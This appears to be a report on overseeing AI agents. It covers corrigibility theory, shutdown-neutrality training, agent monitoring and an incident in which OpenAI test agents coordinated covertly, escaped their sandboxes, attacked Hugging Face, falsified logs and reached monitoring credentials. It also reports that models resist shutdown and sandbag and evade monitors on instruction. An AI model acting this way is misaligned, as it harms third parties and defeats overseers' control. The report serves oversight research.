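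In the extreme case, a robot is certain of its goal. If it is sure that *U* is +10, waiting is worth 10(1 − *e*), which is less than 10 for any error rate above zero. Since anyone might make a mistake, the robot then has a reason to bypass everyone. The incentive to wait can also fade as a robot learns more about what people want and becomes less uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should give machines an appropriate level of uncertainty about their objectives. They also point out that a robot with the right goal may still need correcting because it lacks some fact that the person knows.

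Uncertainty helps only if the robot's beliefs are reasonably accurate. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that programming errors in how an agent represents human preferences can remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command. A mistaken belief about people's competence could do the same in the example above. Suppose the person never errs but the robot believes they are wrong half the time. It values waiting at 6 − 10 × 0.5 = 1, so it acts alone and achieves 2 on average, when waiting would have achieved 6. The person cannot use the off switch to correct the mistake, because the mistake leads the robot to disable the switch.

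Soares and colleagues had already raised a similar objection. They imagine an agent that is unsure how to satisfy people and whose programmers expect to correct it by saying they are dissatisfied. If its instructions define satisfaction as an internal feeling, it may study which drugs produce that feeling. It may also resist anyone who tries to stop it from drugging people, because it is unsure only about which drug is best and does not doubt the faulty definition.

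The original game also assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption and give the example of an agent that helps someone delete files. The person knows whether their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the agent knows whether the deletion code is of the older or the newer type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

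| | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5, because the computer crashes |
| Version 2.0 | −1, because nothing is deleted | +5 |

If the agent always asks, the person can judge only by the version. On 1.0 the average payoff is −1, so they refuse. On 2.0 it is +2, so they agree. Over the four cases, this policy averages (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. The agent does better if it runs older code without asking and asks only about newer code, which averages (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. So even an agent with the same goals as a perfectly rational person should sometimes act before that person can stop it.

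In this example, skipping the question benefits the person. But an overseer who sees only that the agent did not ask cannot tell whether it had a good reason. If the agent could tell the person which type of code it has, the person would make the right decision in every case, for an average of (3 + 5) / 4 = 2, and the agent could always ask. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if the agent can pass on everything it has observed, always deferring is among the best policies. This is another reason to put the relevant facts in an approval prompt.

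Partial improvements in information or communication have less predictable effects. Garber and colleagues found cases in which giving the person more information, or adding a limited channel for messages, makes the agent defer less under the best joint policy, even though the average result does not get worse. Their model still assumes that asking has no downside and that there is only one decision. In the earlier example with values of +10 and −10, an agent would do better to act alone if each question reduced the person's result by more than 4.

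### Corrigibility is harder than either result

Soares and colleagues set five conditions for an agent with a shutdown button:

1. It shuts down when somebody presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent people from pressing the button.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or cause others to press it.
4. Any new agents or subsystems that it builds also obey shutdown commands.
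5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

A fixed reward for shutting down cannot reliably satisfy the second and third conditions together. If the reward is too small, the agent gains by protecting itself from the button. If it is too large, the agent gains by provoking people into pressing it, perhaps by doing something harmful.

*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) explored early on a more refined proposal, which adjusts the reward so that the agent expects to do equally well whether it continues or shuts down. If the agent expects 10 from continuing and 0 from shutting down, it receives a bonus of 10 for shutting down. If it comes to expect 15 from continuing, the bonus rises to 15. The agent therefore has nothing to gain by giving up even a little reward to keep people away from the button.

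Soares and colleagues analysed a version of this idea and found two faults. First, the agent is indifferent to whether the button works, as well as to whether it is pressed. An agent that writes software for construction machinery would not accept even a slight inconvenience to make the machines halt on a shutdown command. Second, the agent has a reason to arrange its own shutdown after bad luck. Suppose it will earn 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches the coin, it expects 5. If it builds a device that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads. The bonus for shutting down is then based on the heads outcome, so the agent expects 10 either way.

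Both faults arise because the agent acts as if nobody will press the button. A safely interruptible learner learns to act on much the same assumption, so it also has no reason to preserve its stop mechanism. The off-switch game avoids this by making the button useful to the agent, but how useful depends on what the agent believes about people. None of the three approaches satisfies all five conditions under realistic assumptions.

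Some researchers expect training to achieve what these formulas do not. *The Veto Variable* reports AI researcher Paul Christiano's view that corrigibility may be self-reinforcing, because a roughly corrigible agent would help people correct its remaining faults. Training that rewards deference could then reach a stable outcome. The paper argues for the opposite tendency, but notes that no current result shows which is right.

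### Training for neutrality about shutdown

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) try to train agents to have no preference about how long they run. Theorems that predict trouble with shutdown assume that an agent can rank every pair of outcomes. Cullen and colleagues want their agents to rank two outcomes only when both have the same running time. The agents should choose at random between a short run and a long one, then do as well as they can in the time they have.

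They test this in small grid worlds where an agent collects coins and can press a button that delays shutdown. In one world, it can reach a coin worth 2 before the normal shutdown, or press the button and reach a coin worth 4. It plays a series of rounds in the same world and cannot remember earlier ones. The reward for a coin in round *i* is

*λ*<sup>*a* − (*i* − 1)/*k*</sup> × *c*/*m*,

where *c* is the coin's value, *m* is the most the agent could have collected in a run of that length, *k* is the number of possible lengths, *a* is the number of times it has already chosen that length, and *λ* is 0.9. If it has chosen the long run ten times in a row, another long run earns 0.59 of the normal reward, while a short run earns 1.69 times the normal reward. Since the agent can't remember what it chose, it can't alternate on purpose, and the best it can do is choose at random.

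On new grids, agents trained this way scored about 0.75 out of 1 for both usefulness and neutrality. They were 11 to 18 per cent more useful than agents trained with ordinary rewards. A language model that answered written versions of the puzzles scored 1.0 for usefulness and 0.96 for neutrality. According to a summary of a later version, also called *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, four language models gave something up to influence their shutdown in a smaller share of answers after this training than after ordinary training, a difference of 5 to 20 percentage points.

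The usefulness score overstates how well neutral agents perform because it compares each run only with others of the same length. In the example, a fully neutral agent collects 3 on average and one that always delays shutdown collects 4, yet both receive the maximum usefulness score. Cullen and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that this loss would be smaller in the wider world, where neutral agents would act roughly as if they could not affect the chance of shutdown. They have not yet tested the training on agents doing real work. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes neutrality as removing one source of resistance, the preference for running longer. An agent might still resist for other reasons, such as doubting that a stop request is genuine.

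### How far the theory applies to language models

Developers do not give a language-model agent an explicit table of values or a probability distribution over what its user wants. The off-switch game therefore does not describe how such an agent makes decisions, though it does show what behaviour designers should encourage. An agent may also express doubt without acting on it. In the experiment by Järviniemi and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, several models continued an attack that they had said would harm real people. Soares and colleagues thought a workable framework would probably look nothing like theirs.

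Most deployed models do not learn during use, so stopping one session has no effect on the next. But developers may later train models on records of those sessions. If they score every interrupted session as a failure, they may teach the model to avoid whatever leads people to interrupt, much as the robot interrupted in the rain learned to stay indoors. Orseau and Armstrong warn that leaving those sessions out is also likely to bias what the agent learns. Developers often train language models with policy-search methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether such methods can be made safely interruptible.

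Current models rarely resist shutdown. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) found that seven models failed to comply with between 0.8 and 3.6 per cent of shutdown requests, depending on the setting. But if an agent obeyed every request, anyone who could put text in front of it could stop it. When Biyani and colleagues hid stop requests in files and other data that the models read during a task, one model stopped in 26 of 32 cases. A stop request sent as a message should therefore carry a signature that the agent can check.

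### Training agents to ask, report and stop

Designers can also reduce the need for people to interrupt by training agents to stop at the right moment themselves. Claude Code already asks questions on complex tasks more often than its users interrupt it. However, *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) observes that developers mainly train language models to answer questions, which gives the models little guidance on when to ask one.

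The way an agent is scored affects whether it should stop to ask a question. Suppose a correct result scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and a question also scores 0 because it does not finish the task. The agent should then always guess, however unsure it is. If it can instead ask, receive the answer and finish the task for a total of 0.9, it should ask whenever its chance of guessing correctly is below 90 per cent. If a wrong result then scores −1 instead of 0, a guess with probability *p* of being right scores 2*p* − 1 on average, and the agent should ask whenever *p* is below 95 per cent. The penalty should be larger for actions that are hard to undo, such as payments.

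The agent also has to ask a useful question. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) gives the example of a user who requests a figure from a company's accounts when the table has figures for both 2018 and 2019. Asking "Which year?" would resolve the ambiguity without wasting the user's time on a vague question like "Can you tell me more?" The paper's training method rewards the decision to ask and separately measures how much each question helps recover the missing fact.

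Training should also reward a model for reporting that a task is impossible. If an honest report of failure earns nothing, even a small chance of passing by cheating offers a higher expected reward. After its agents persisted with apparently impossible test tasks and broke into outside systems, OpenAI extended its use of graders that reward a model for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely (*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026).

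OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares that model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on tests of this behaviour. Lower figures are better.

| Behaviour in the test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to get round a refusal by an automated reviewer | 5% | 0% |
| Looks for a way round a warning or access error | 64% | 19% |
| Attacks an off-limits system during very hard or impossible security tasks | 55.4% | 0% |
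| Causes an unwanted outcome in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| The same, with rules on when to ask the user | 8.0% | 3.0% |

Training and instructions both seem to help. The rules on when to ask reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0 to 7.4 per cent, but made less difference to GPT-6 Astra, whose rate fell from 6.8 to 4.3 per cent. GPT-6 Astra's predecessor was also ten times as likely to fail to report that a search tool was unavailable. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement, reports that on difficult or impossible tasks the predecessor went beyond the authorised target 48 per cent of the time, compared with 0 per cent for GPT-6 Astra.

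OpenAI built the tests of automated refusals and warnings after it finished training GPT-6 Astra, so the model could not have trained on them. But the comparison does not show which changes in training produced the improvement, and OpenAI cautions that an absence of failures in these tests does not mean the model will respect every limit elsewhere. GPT-6 Astra's ability to recognise simulations could also have improved its results, yet it still looked for a way round nearly one barrier in five.

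Developers also need to measure how often an agent gives up on tasks it could have finished. Suppose 20 of 1,000 tasks are impossible. If the agent correctly reports 19 of them but also reports 5 per cent of the other 980 as impossible, 49 of its 68 reports will be wrong. Overseers who find that most reports are wrong may stop reading them and just tell the agent to keep trying. Each report should therefore list what the agent tried and what it would need to continue, so that a person can quickly tell whether the task is impossible.

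## Monitoring a deployed system and acting on what it shows

It helps overseers when an agent reports its own problems, but they also need to find the problems it does not report. Monitoring is a cycle in which the organisation records what the system does, detects signs of trouble, sorts the alarms by urgency (triage), decides how to respond and intervenes. It then revises the design to make the problem less likely to recur.

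*Emergent Behavior and Uncertainty in IoT-Enhanced Business Processes* (Pegoraro, Pettinari and colleagues, 2026) explains why emergent behaviour makes such a cycle difficult. It describes a warehouse where people, robots and software from several companies work side by side. One firm's delivery robot might stop where another firm's loading robot needs to move. The warehouse's operators do not know in advance what to monitor, and their rules for telling normal from abnormal cover only situations someone foresaw. Even a sensible correction to one machine can disturb another. The paper proposes research on these problems but does not test a solution.

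The cycle can also fail after detection has worked, as it did at OpenAI in 2026. OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and some OpenAI staff had seen warning signs for weeks.

### What to record

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated that incident with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, but the records were incomplete. Its report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), draws on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate when things happened. Most transcripts also lacked a small part of the agent's activity, partly because the agents' virtual computers had reset.

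According to OpenAI's technical report, many agents also shared one credential for a service they all used. An entry under a shared credential shows that some agent did something, but not which one. A useful log should therefore contain at least:

- the agent, its task, the model version and a credential that belongs to that agent alone
- each action and its actual result, with the exact time
- the model's written reasoning
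- every approval, refusal and intervention by a person
- anything the agent writes where other agents can read it.

The last item can reveal group behaviour that is hard to see in any single transcript. METR's investigators reconstructed events by tracing messages in a shared store back to the agents that wrote and read them.

A log is also unreliable if the agent can change it. METR found that agents had falsified some of the records of tool use in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, at least 96 of them. All the cases it found were small experiments, but it could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. Both statements can be true only if those logs differ from the transcripts that METR received. An organisation can reduce this uncertainty by keeping two records in separate places, such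 as a transcript and a network log, and comparing them.

More logging also means collecting more private data, since an office agent's log will contain customers' emails and bank details. The organisation has to limit who can read the log and how long it is kept, but, as with backups, it must keep the log long enough to cover problems that people notice late.

### Why most alarms are false

Nobody can read every log, so automated monitors select sessions for people to review. Even a good monitor raises mostly false alarms when harmful sessions are rare. Suppose one session in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor flags 95 per cent of harmful sessions and 1 per cent of harmless ones. In a million sessions, it flags 95 harmful and 9,999 harmless ones, or about 105 false alarms for each true one. At three minutes per alarm, a person would need about 500 hours to check them all.

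A second monitor can examine the flagged sessions more thoroughly before a person sees them. The table is based on the assumption that this monitor keeps 90 per cent of true alarms and dismisses 99 per cent of false ones.

| | Harmful sessions | Harmless sessions |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100 | 999,900 |
| Flagged by the first monitor | 95 | 9,999 |
| Still flagged after the second | about 86 | about 100 |

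People now check 186 alarms, which takes about nine hours, and nearly half are real. The second monitor examines only 1 per cent of the sessions, so it can use about 100 times as much computing power on each one as the first monitor does and still use the same total. But the two monitors together miss 14 harmful sessions instead of 5.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitor that works in stages. Small classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) it produces. They pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which use progressively more computing power and examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. The most serious cases go to staff. OpenAI estimates that the monitor adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the activity it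 monitors.

An earlier OpenAI monitor, for coding agents used inside the company, shows that filtering can greatly reduce people's work. IT Brief UK reports that in five months it covered tens of millions of agent sessions and raised about 1,000 moderate alerts, many of them from deliberate tests by staff, and none at the highest level. If there were 20 million sessions, that is one alert per 20,000 sessions, whereas a monitor with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would have raised about 200,000 false alerts.

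The monitor also flagged every case that employees had reported separately, along with others they had not reported. This is encouraging, but it doesn't give a detection rate, because the comparison leaves out any case that both the employees and the monitor missed. The same applies to the 95 per cent in the example. A developer can measure detection only for kinds of harm that somebody has already identified, so people should also read a random sample of sessions that no monitor flagged.

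The proportion of false alarms also depends on the type of work. If 3 per cent of sessions were harmful, the first monitor alone would raise about three true alarms for each false one. An organisation should therefore set separate alarm thresholds for routine office work and for tests that tempt agents to cheat.

### Reading a model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act or answer. In chain-of-thought monitoring, another model reads this text for signs of unwanted behaviour, usually together with the agent's actions. For example, a payment of £1,840 looks the same in a list of transactions whether or not the agent found a matching order. If the agent's reasoning reads "no order found, but paying will close the task", a monitor can flag the payment, possibly before the money leaves.

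OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring a model's chain of thought can be far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone. In the Hugging Face incident, for example, one agent wrote, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it". Although the agents tried to falsify records of their actions, METR found that they seemed uninterested in disguising their reasoning. METR suggests that this may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought. If developers penalised a model for incriminating reasoning, it might learn to leave the reasoning out and still misbehave.

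Written reasoning can also simply omit the relevant thought, as it often did in the UK AI Security Institute's experiment with simulated attacks.

Newer models may be harder to monitor. OpenAI found a "substantial decrease" in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that Astra can control its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected and could sometimes complete sabotage tasks unnoticed. In one test, telling Astra that a monitor was present could make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately, according to a system card passage quoted by Gizmodo.

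OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides coded messages in ordinary-looking text. It therefore thinks the risk of Astra evading monitoring may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning, since a model that must work through a hard problem in writing leaves more for a monitor to read. The evidence of evasion comes mostly from tests where OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so it is better evidence of Astra's ability to do so than of its tendency to.

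Lower monitorability also makes other safety results harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Suppose each model misbehaved 100 times, but the monitor caught 80 of Sol's cases and only 40 of Astra's because Astra's reasoning revealed less. Astra would then receive half as many flags without behaving any better. Astra also scored better on tests that measured its actions, such as whether it tried to get round a refusal, so at least some of the improvement is probably real.

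OpenAI concludes that it needs ways to audit models without relying on the chain of thought. The classifiers that inspect internal activity are one way. Records of network traffic and file changes are another, and they stay useful no matter how little a model writes.

Monitoring models can make poor judgments even when the reasoning they review is easy to read. METR's investigators had to delegate much of their analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident. METR reports that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, and the reviewing model did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR had no specific evidence that the reviewing model lied, but could not rule it out.

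### How separate agents became a group

For many training tasks and tests, OpenAI runs each agent in its own closed environment, without internet access or permission to contact other agents. In 2026 the agents could still fetch software from an internal package store. On 12 May, according to OpenAI's technical report, an agent in training could not find a file its task required. It reasoned that another agent might have the file, so it left a note in the store asking for it. The next day, other agents found similar notes, and over time the notes became a message board. At this stage the agents used only access that OpenAI had given them.

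OpenAI had not designed or foreseen this behaviour. It trains agents to cooperate through an official tool, and it believes the habit carried over to tasks without the tool. Training then reinforced the habit in rare cases where agents used improvised channels. When OpenAI later reviewed one training run, it found that the rate of serious cases, such as sharing data, had risen sharply. A chart of all unauthorised communication would have hidden this rise, because the overall rate had stayed fairly constant.

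By late May, agents had also reached the internet without permission, and in late June some gained administrator access to the package store. OpenAI rebuilt the store in early July, which erased the message board, but on 8 July the agents created a new one.

These agents were taking ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks in which an agent has to attack a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. The test included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had solved, some of which may be impossible. OpenAI found that these made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board during the incident. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that a model had solved. Agents with more computing power for reasoning were also more likely to join the board.

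About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main board, and they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. The agents divided up the work. Some looked for weaknesses, others searched for credentials or coordinated, and one handed out hundreds of assignments. Because the results would help the others, some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own task.

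About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents already established on the board took part. A few refused, and one vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access to data. A shared service had connected agents that the designers treated as separate, as also happened in the AI Security Institute's tests later that month.

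### Why the warnings did not stop the tests

OpenAI had several chances to notice what was happening.

| Date | What staff learned | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent use the message board, and saw agents reach the internet without permission | Training and testing continued |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to agents that were using the package store as a message board and a route through the network | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
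| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had administrator access to the store | They revoked the access, blocked the known weaknesses and rebuilt the store, and tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual activity linked to the store's credentials | Staff stopped the tests, and on 20 July they connected the agents to the break-in |

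The 27 June alert shows that detection alone is not enough. The on-call staff correctly traced the activity to the test and found the message board, but they let the test continue, and OpenAI does not explain why. The test measured hacking ability, so hacking attempts may have looked normal. Messages between agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart are harder to explain that way.

Eight days later, the leaders responsible for detection and response still did not know about the board or understand why the communication mattered. They handled the events of 5 July as a security problem and fixed the weaknesses they had found. This was necessary, but it did not change the agents' tendency to look for ways to communicate. The agents were back on the internet a day after testing resumed.

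OpenAI attributes part of the problem to how it classifies incidents. New kinds of agent behaviour may not fit the usual categories of safety or security, and recognising them can require specialists from several teams. For the same incident, a security engineer may see a vulnerability to patch, while an alignment researcher may see evidence about how the model behaves. The late-May team had information that could have changed the response in July, but staff had no clear rule about which behaviour to report or to whom.

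Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* quotes the technical report's conclusion that early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. OpenAI went further in its shorter public account, published the same day, and wrote that some of them "should have". Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that the company did not learn of the breach until a week after it happened.

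The response on 19 July was also slow compared with the agents. Staff began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five hours after the alert at 12:03. In that time, agents gained administrator control of part of OpenAI's own cloud systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for security monitoring sensors, which might have let them interfere with the monitoring itself. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the research model's family, but six days later it found another version still running.

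### What the independent investigation confirms

The investigators from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices in July and August. METR took no payment for the work, but it used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but METR says its report notes any redaction that removed something important to its conclusions. The investigation supports OpenAI's main claims that the agents found each other, cooperated on a large scale and attacked Hugging Face knowing that this was outside their task.

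The two accounts differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI describes attempts to cheat by looking up solutions online as a primary cause. METR found that within hours of creating the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the answers. But they believed the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained each answer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. In a sample of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, this was the primary motive for about 60 per cent, while about 30 per cent were looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts. An AI model classified the motives, and the investigators did not have time to check the results in detail.

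OpenAI acknowledges the agents' concern about the scorer in its analysis, so the disagreement is mostly about emphasis, but it still affects the remedy. Hiding the answers better may help if agents want the answers, but if they want to deceive a scorer, designers also need to give them an acceptable way to report that a task is impossible. In this case the agents gained nothing, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how they had found the answers.

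METR also searched the transcripts for agents that thought of alerting a person. It found between three and six, none of which alerted anyone. Some wrote that reporting was not their task, and others that they had no way to do it. A simple reporting channel would have given the second group a way to report, though it would not have persuaded every agent. With about 1,200 agents on the board, one report would have been enough to start an investigation.

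The investigation did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, response or planned reforms, so it cannot confirm the company's claims about how well its monitoring would have worked.

### Judging a monitor in hindsight

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors covered most use of its internal coding agents and many training runs, but not the tests in this incident. OpenAI also ran these tests without protections that it gives its customers, including instructions to stay within bounds and an automatic reviewer of risky actions. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that using the instructions and software from its public product could reduce its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

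OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have caught the first relevant activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Even if the team had taken an hour to confirm the alert and stop the tests, it would have finished almost a full day before the breach.

The estimate is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But it comes from testing a monitor on an incident whose outcome the monitor's developers already knew. OpenAI acknowledges that, for its review of past runs, it used hindsight from the investigation to improve its monitors' detection of this kind of behaviour. A monitor improved this way should do well on the same case. For example, a rule that flags any note left in the package store would have caught these agents on 12 May, but it would miss agents that communicate through a public website.

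A fairer evaluation would fix the monitor's design first and then apply it to incidents that its developers had not studied. It would also count how often the monitor would have paged staff about harmless runs in the same weeks, because OpenAI's estimate gives a warning time but no false-alarm rate. Paging staff also does not stop a test by itself. On 27 June, two weeks before the breach, staff investigated a genuine alert and let the test continue.

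### Who can stop a run, and how quickly

Many of OpenAI's reforms concern what happens after an alert. OpenAI is drawing up a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, graded by severity. The list includes attempts to get round a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents or separate runs. Under such a list, the team that saw the message board in late May would have had to report it without first judging whether it was important.

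OpenAI's revised incident plan is also meant to specify who may pause or end an activity, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart. Responders paged about a severe alert can already end the experiment. It makes sense to give more people the power to stop a run than to restart it, because a mistaken stop usually wastes some hours of work, whereas the restart on 7 July allowed the agents to build a new message board. OpenAI has not said publicly which roles will have the power to restart, so outsiders can't check whether every duty has been assigned.

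OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags a concern. For the most severe alerts, such as a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages safety, security and research staff at any hour. They then have a further 30 minutes to show that the alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

Under the second limit, a severe alert stops the activity unless somebody shows that it is safe to continue. In June, by contrast, the test continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. The new rule protects against uncertainty and slow decisions, but only if severe alerts are fairly accurate. If 105 in every 106 were false, staff would either pause harmless work all the time or learn to dismiss alerts too quickly.

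A large group of agents can still do a lot in an hour. If each takes 160 actions an hour, 700 agents will take 112,000 actions before the second limit expires. The first 30 minutes also begin only when the monitoring system flags the concern, which may be well after the behaviour starts. The rule therefore suits a slow build-up, like the days between the new message board and the breach, better than a sudden attack.

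To stop faster-moving harm, OpenAI is developing software that would end a test automatically if the people it pages do not respond within a short time. It is also building tools to find and halt every run of a particular kind, which would have helped with the version of the research model that staff overlooked. It eventually aims to have severe problems trigger fully autonomous shutdown and lesser ones trigger milder responses. Automatic shutdown suits tests because stopping one early usually loses only data, but an agent halfway through moving customer accounts would need a safe state to stop in. At a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, automatic shutdown would end about 10,000 of every million harmless sessions, so the system needs either a much more accurate trigger or, instead of shutdown, a pause that staff can easily lift.

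OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all training by reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It monitors all tool use by GPT-6 Astra, including when customers use the model. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, once the new safety and security requirements were in place.

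### From an incident to a better design

The last step of the cycle is to correct the cause as well as the damage. After 5 July, OpenAI blocked the weaknesses it knew about, but the agents found others. It is now making broader changes by rewarding agents for stopping safely, separating them from shared services, and training them to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. A developer can also use the record of tasks that no model has ever solved to remove those tasks before a test starts, or to decide which runs to watch more closely.

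Companies can also learn from each other's incidents, but only if someone collects the lessons. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, left test environments or faked results. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. Those researchers would need to run the models involved and examine their training data. In the Hugging Face case, METR's investigators could not run the research model that drove the attack because OpenAI had blocked access to it, and their remit did not cover how its behaviour arose in training.

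## Keeping overseers attentive and competent

An urgent alert helps only if the person who answers it still understands the system and knows how to intervene. Watching a reliable system gives people little practice at either. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this problem in industrial plants.

### The irony of automation

Engineers automate a plant because machines control it better than people do, then leave people to watch the machines and take over when something goes wrong. The better the automation works, the less practice people get at taking over. They also have to take over when the plant is behaving abnormally, which demands more skill than routine operation.

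Practised operators bring a plant to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while those out of practice overshoot and may be unable to tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault or from their own last adjustment. Knowledge fades too, because people most easily recall what they use often. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on staff who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. Programmers who learned to code before they had AI agents may be in the same position as those staff.

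Taking over also requires situation awareness, which means perceiving and understanding what is happening in and around a system. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A person summoned by an alarm has no such preparation. Someone called to stop a coding agent may not know what it has changed or why.

Automation bias, or accepting a system's output even when it is wrong, can affect people with good situation awareness. For example, a clerk may know that a supplier's bank details changed yesterday and still approve the payment because the agent marked it as checked.

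Bainbridge cites studies showing that even highly motivated people cannot effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but someone still has to notice if the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If the computer makes decisions faster than a person and takes more into account, the person can't check those decisions in real time and can only judge whether they seem acceptable.

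*The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed three fields that depend on critical technology and found that the ironies persisted even though the technology had become faster and more reliable. This follows from Bainbridge's argument, because a system that rarely fails gives its operators even less practice.

### Why people miss rare problems

People are worse at finding things that seldom appear, which psychologists call the low-prevalence or rare-target effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner drew attention to it in 2005. In a typical experiment, people look at a series of screens and say whether each one contains a target, while the researchers vary the share of screens with targets. When at most one screen in ten has a target, untrained searchers can miss 40 per cent or more of the targets, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

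The effect can be much larger for very rare targets. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game that involves looking for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time.

Experts also miss rare targets. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that researchers slipped 50 scans with breast cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the cancers.

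People miss rare targets partly because their minds wander. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared 60 people's searches for targets that appeared on 10 or 50 per cent of screens. They attribute most misses of the rare targets to wandering attention. An overseer who has seen hundreds of harmless actions in a row can easily lose focus too.

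Looking for a shape in a picture is a different task from judging an agent's work, so these miss rates may not carry over. But people also did badly in studies where they checked algorithms. Walter (2023) cites an online experiment by Biermann and colleagues in which participants could not identify and improve wrong recommendations from an algorithm. The testers in Anthropic's experiment stopped 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands.

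### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A trained employee sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash.

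| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Drives itself at roughly 45 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the woman, but never classifies her as a pedestrian or predicts her path | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Determines that a collision is imminent, and holds back emergency braking for a second | Still looking down |
| About 1 | Still holding back | Looks up |
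| 0.02 | Travelling at 39 mph | Begins to steer away |

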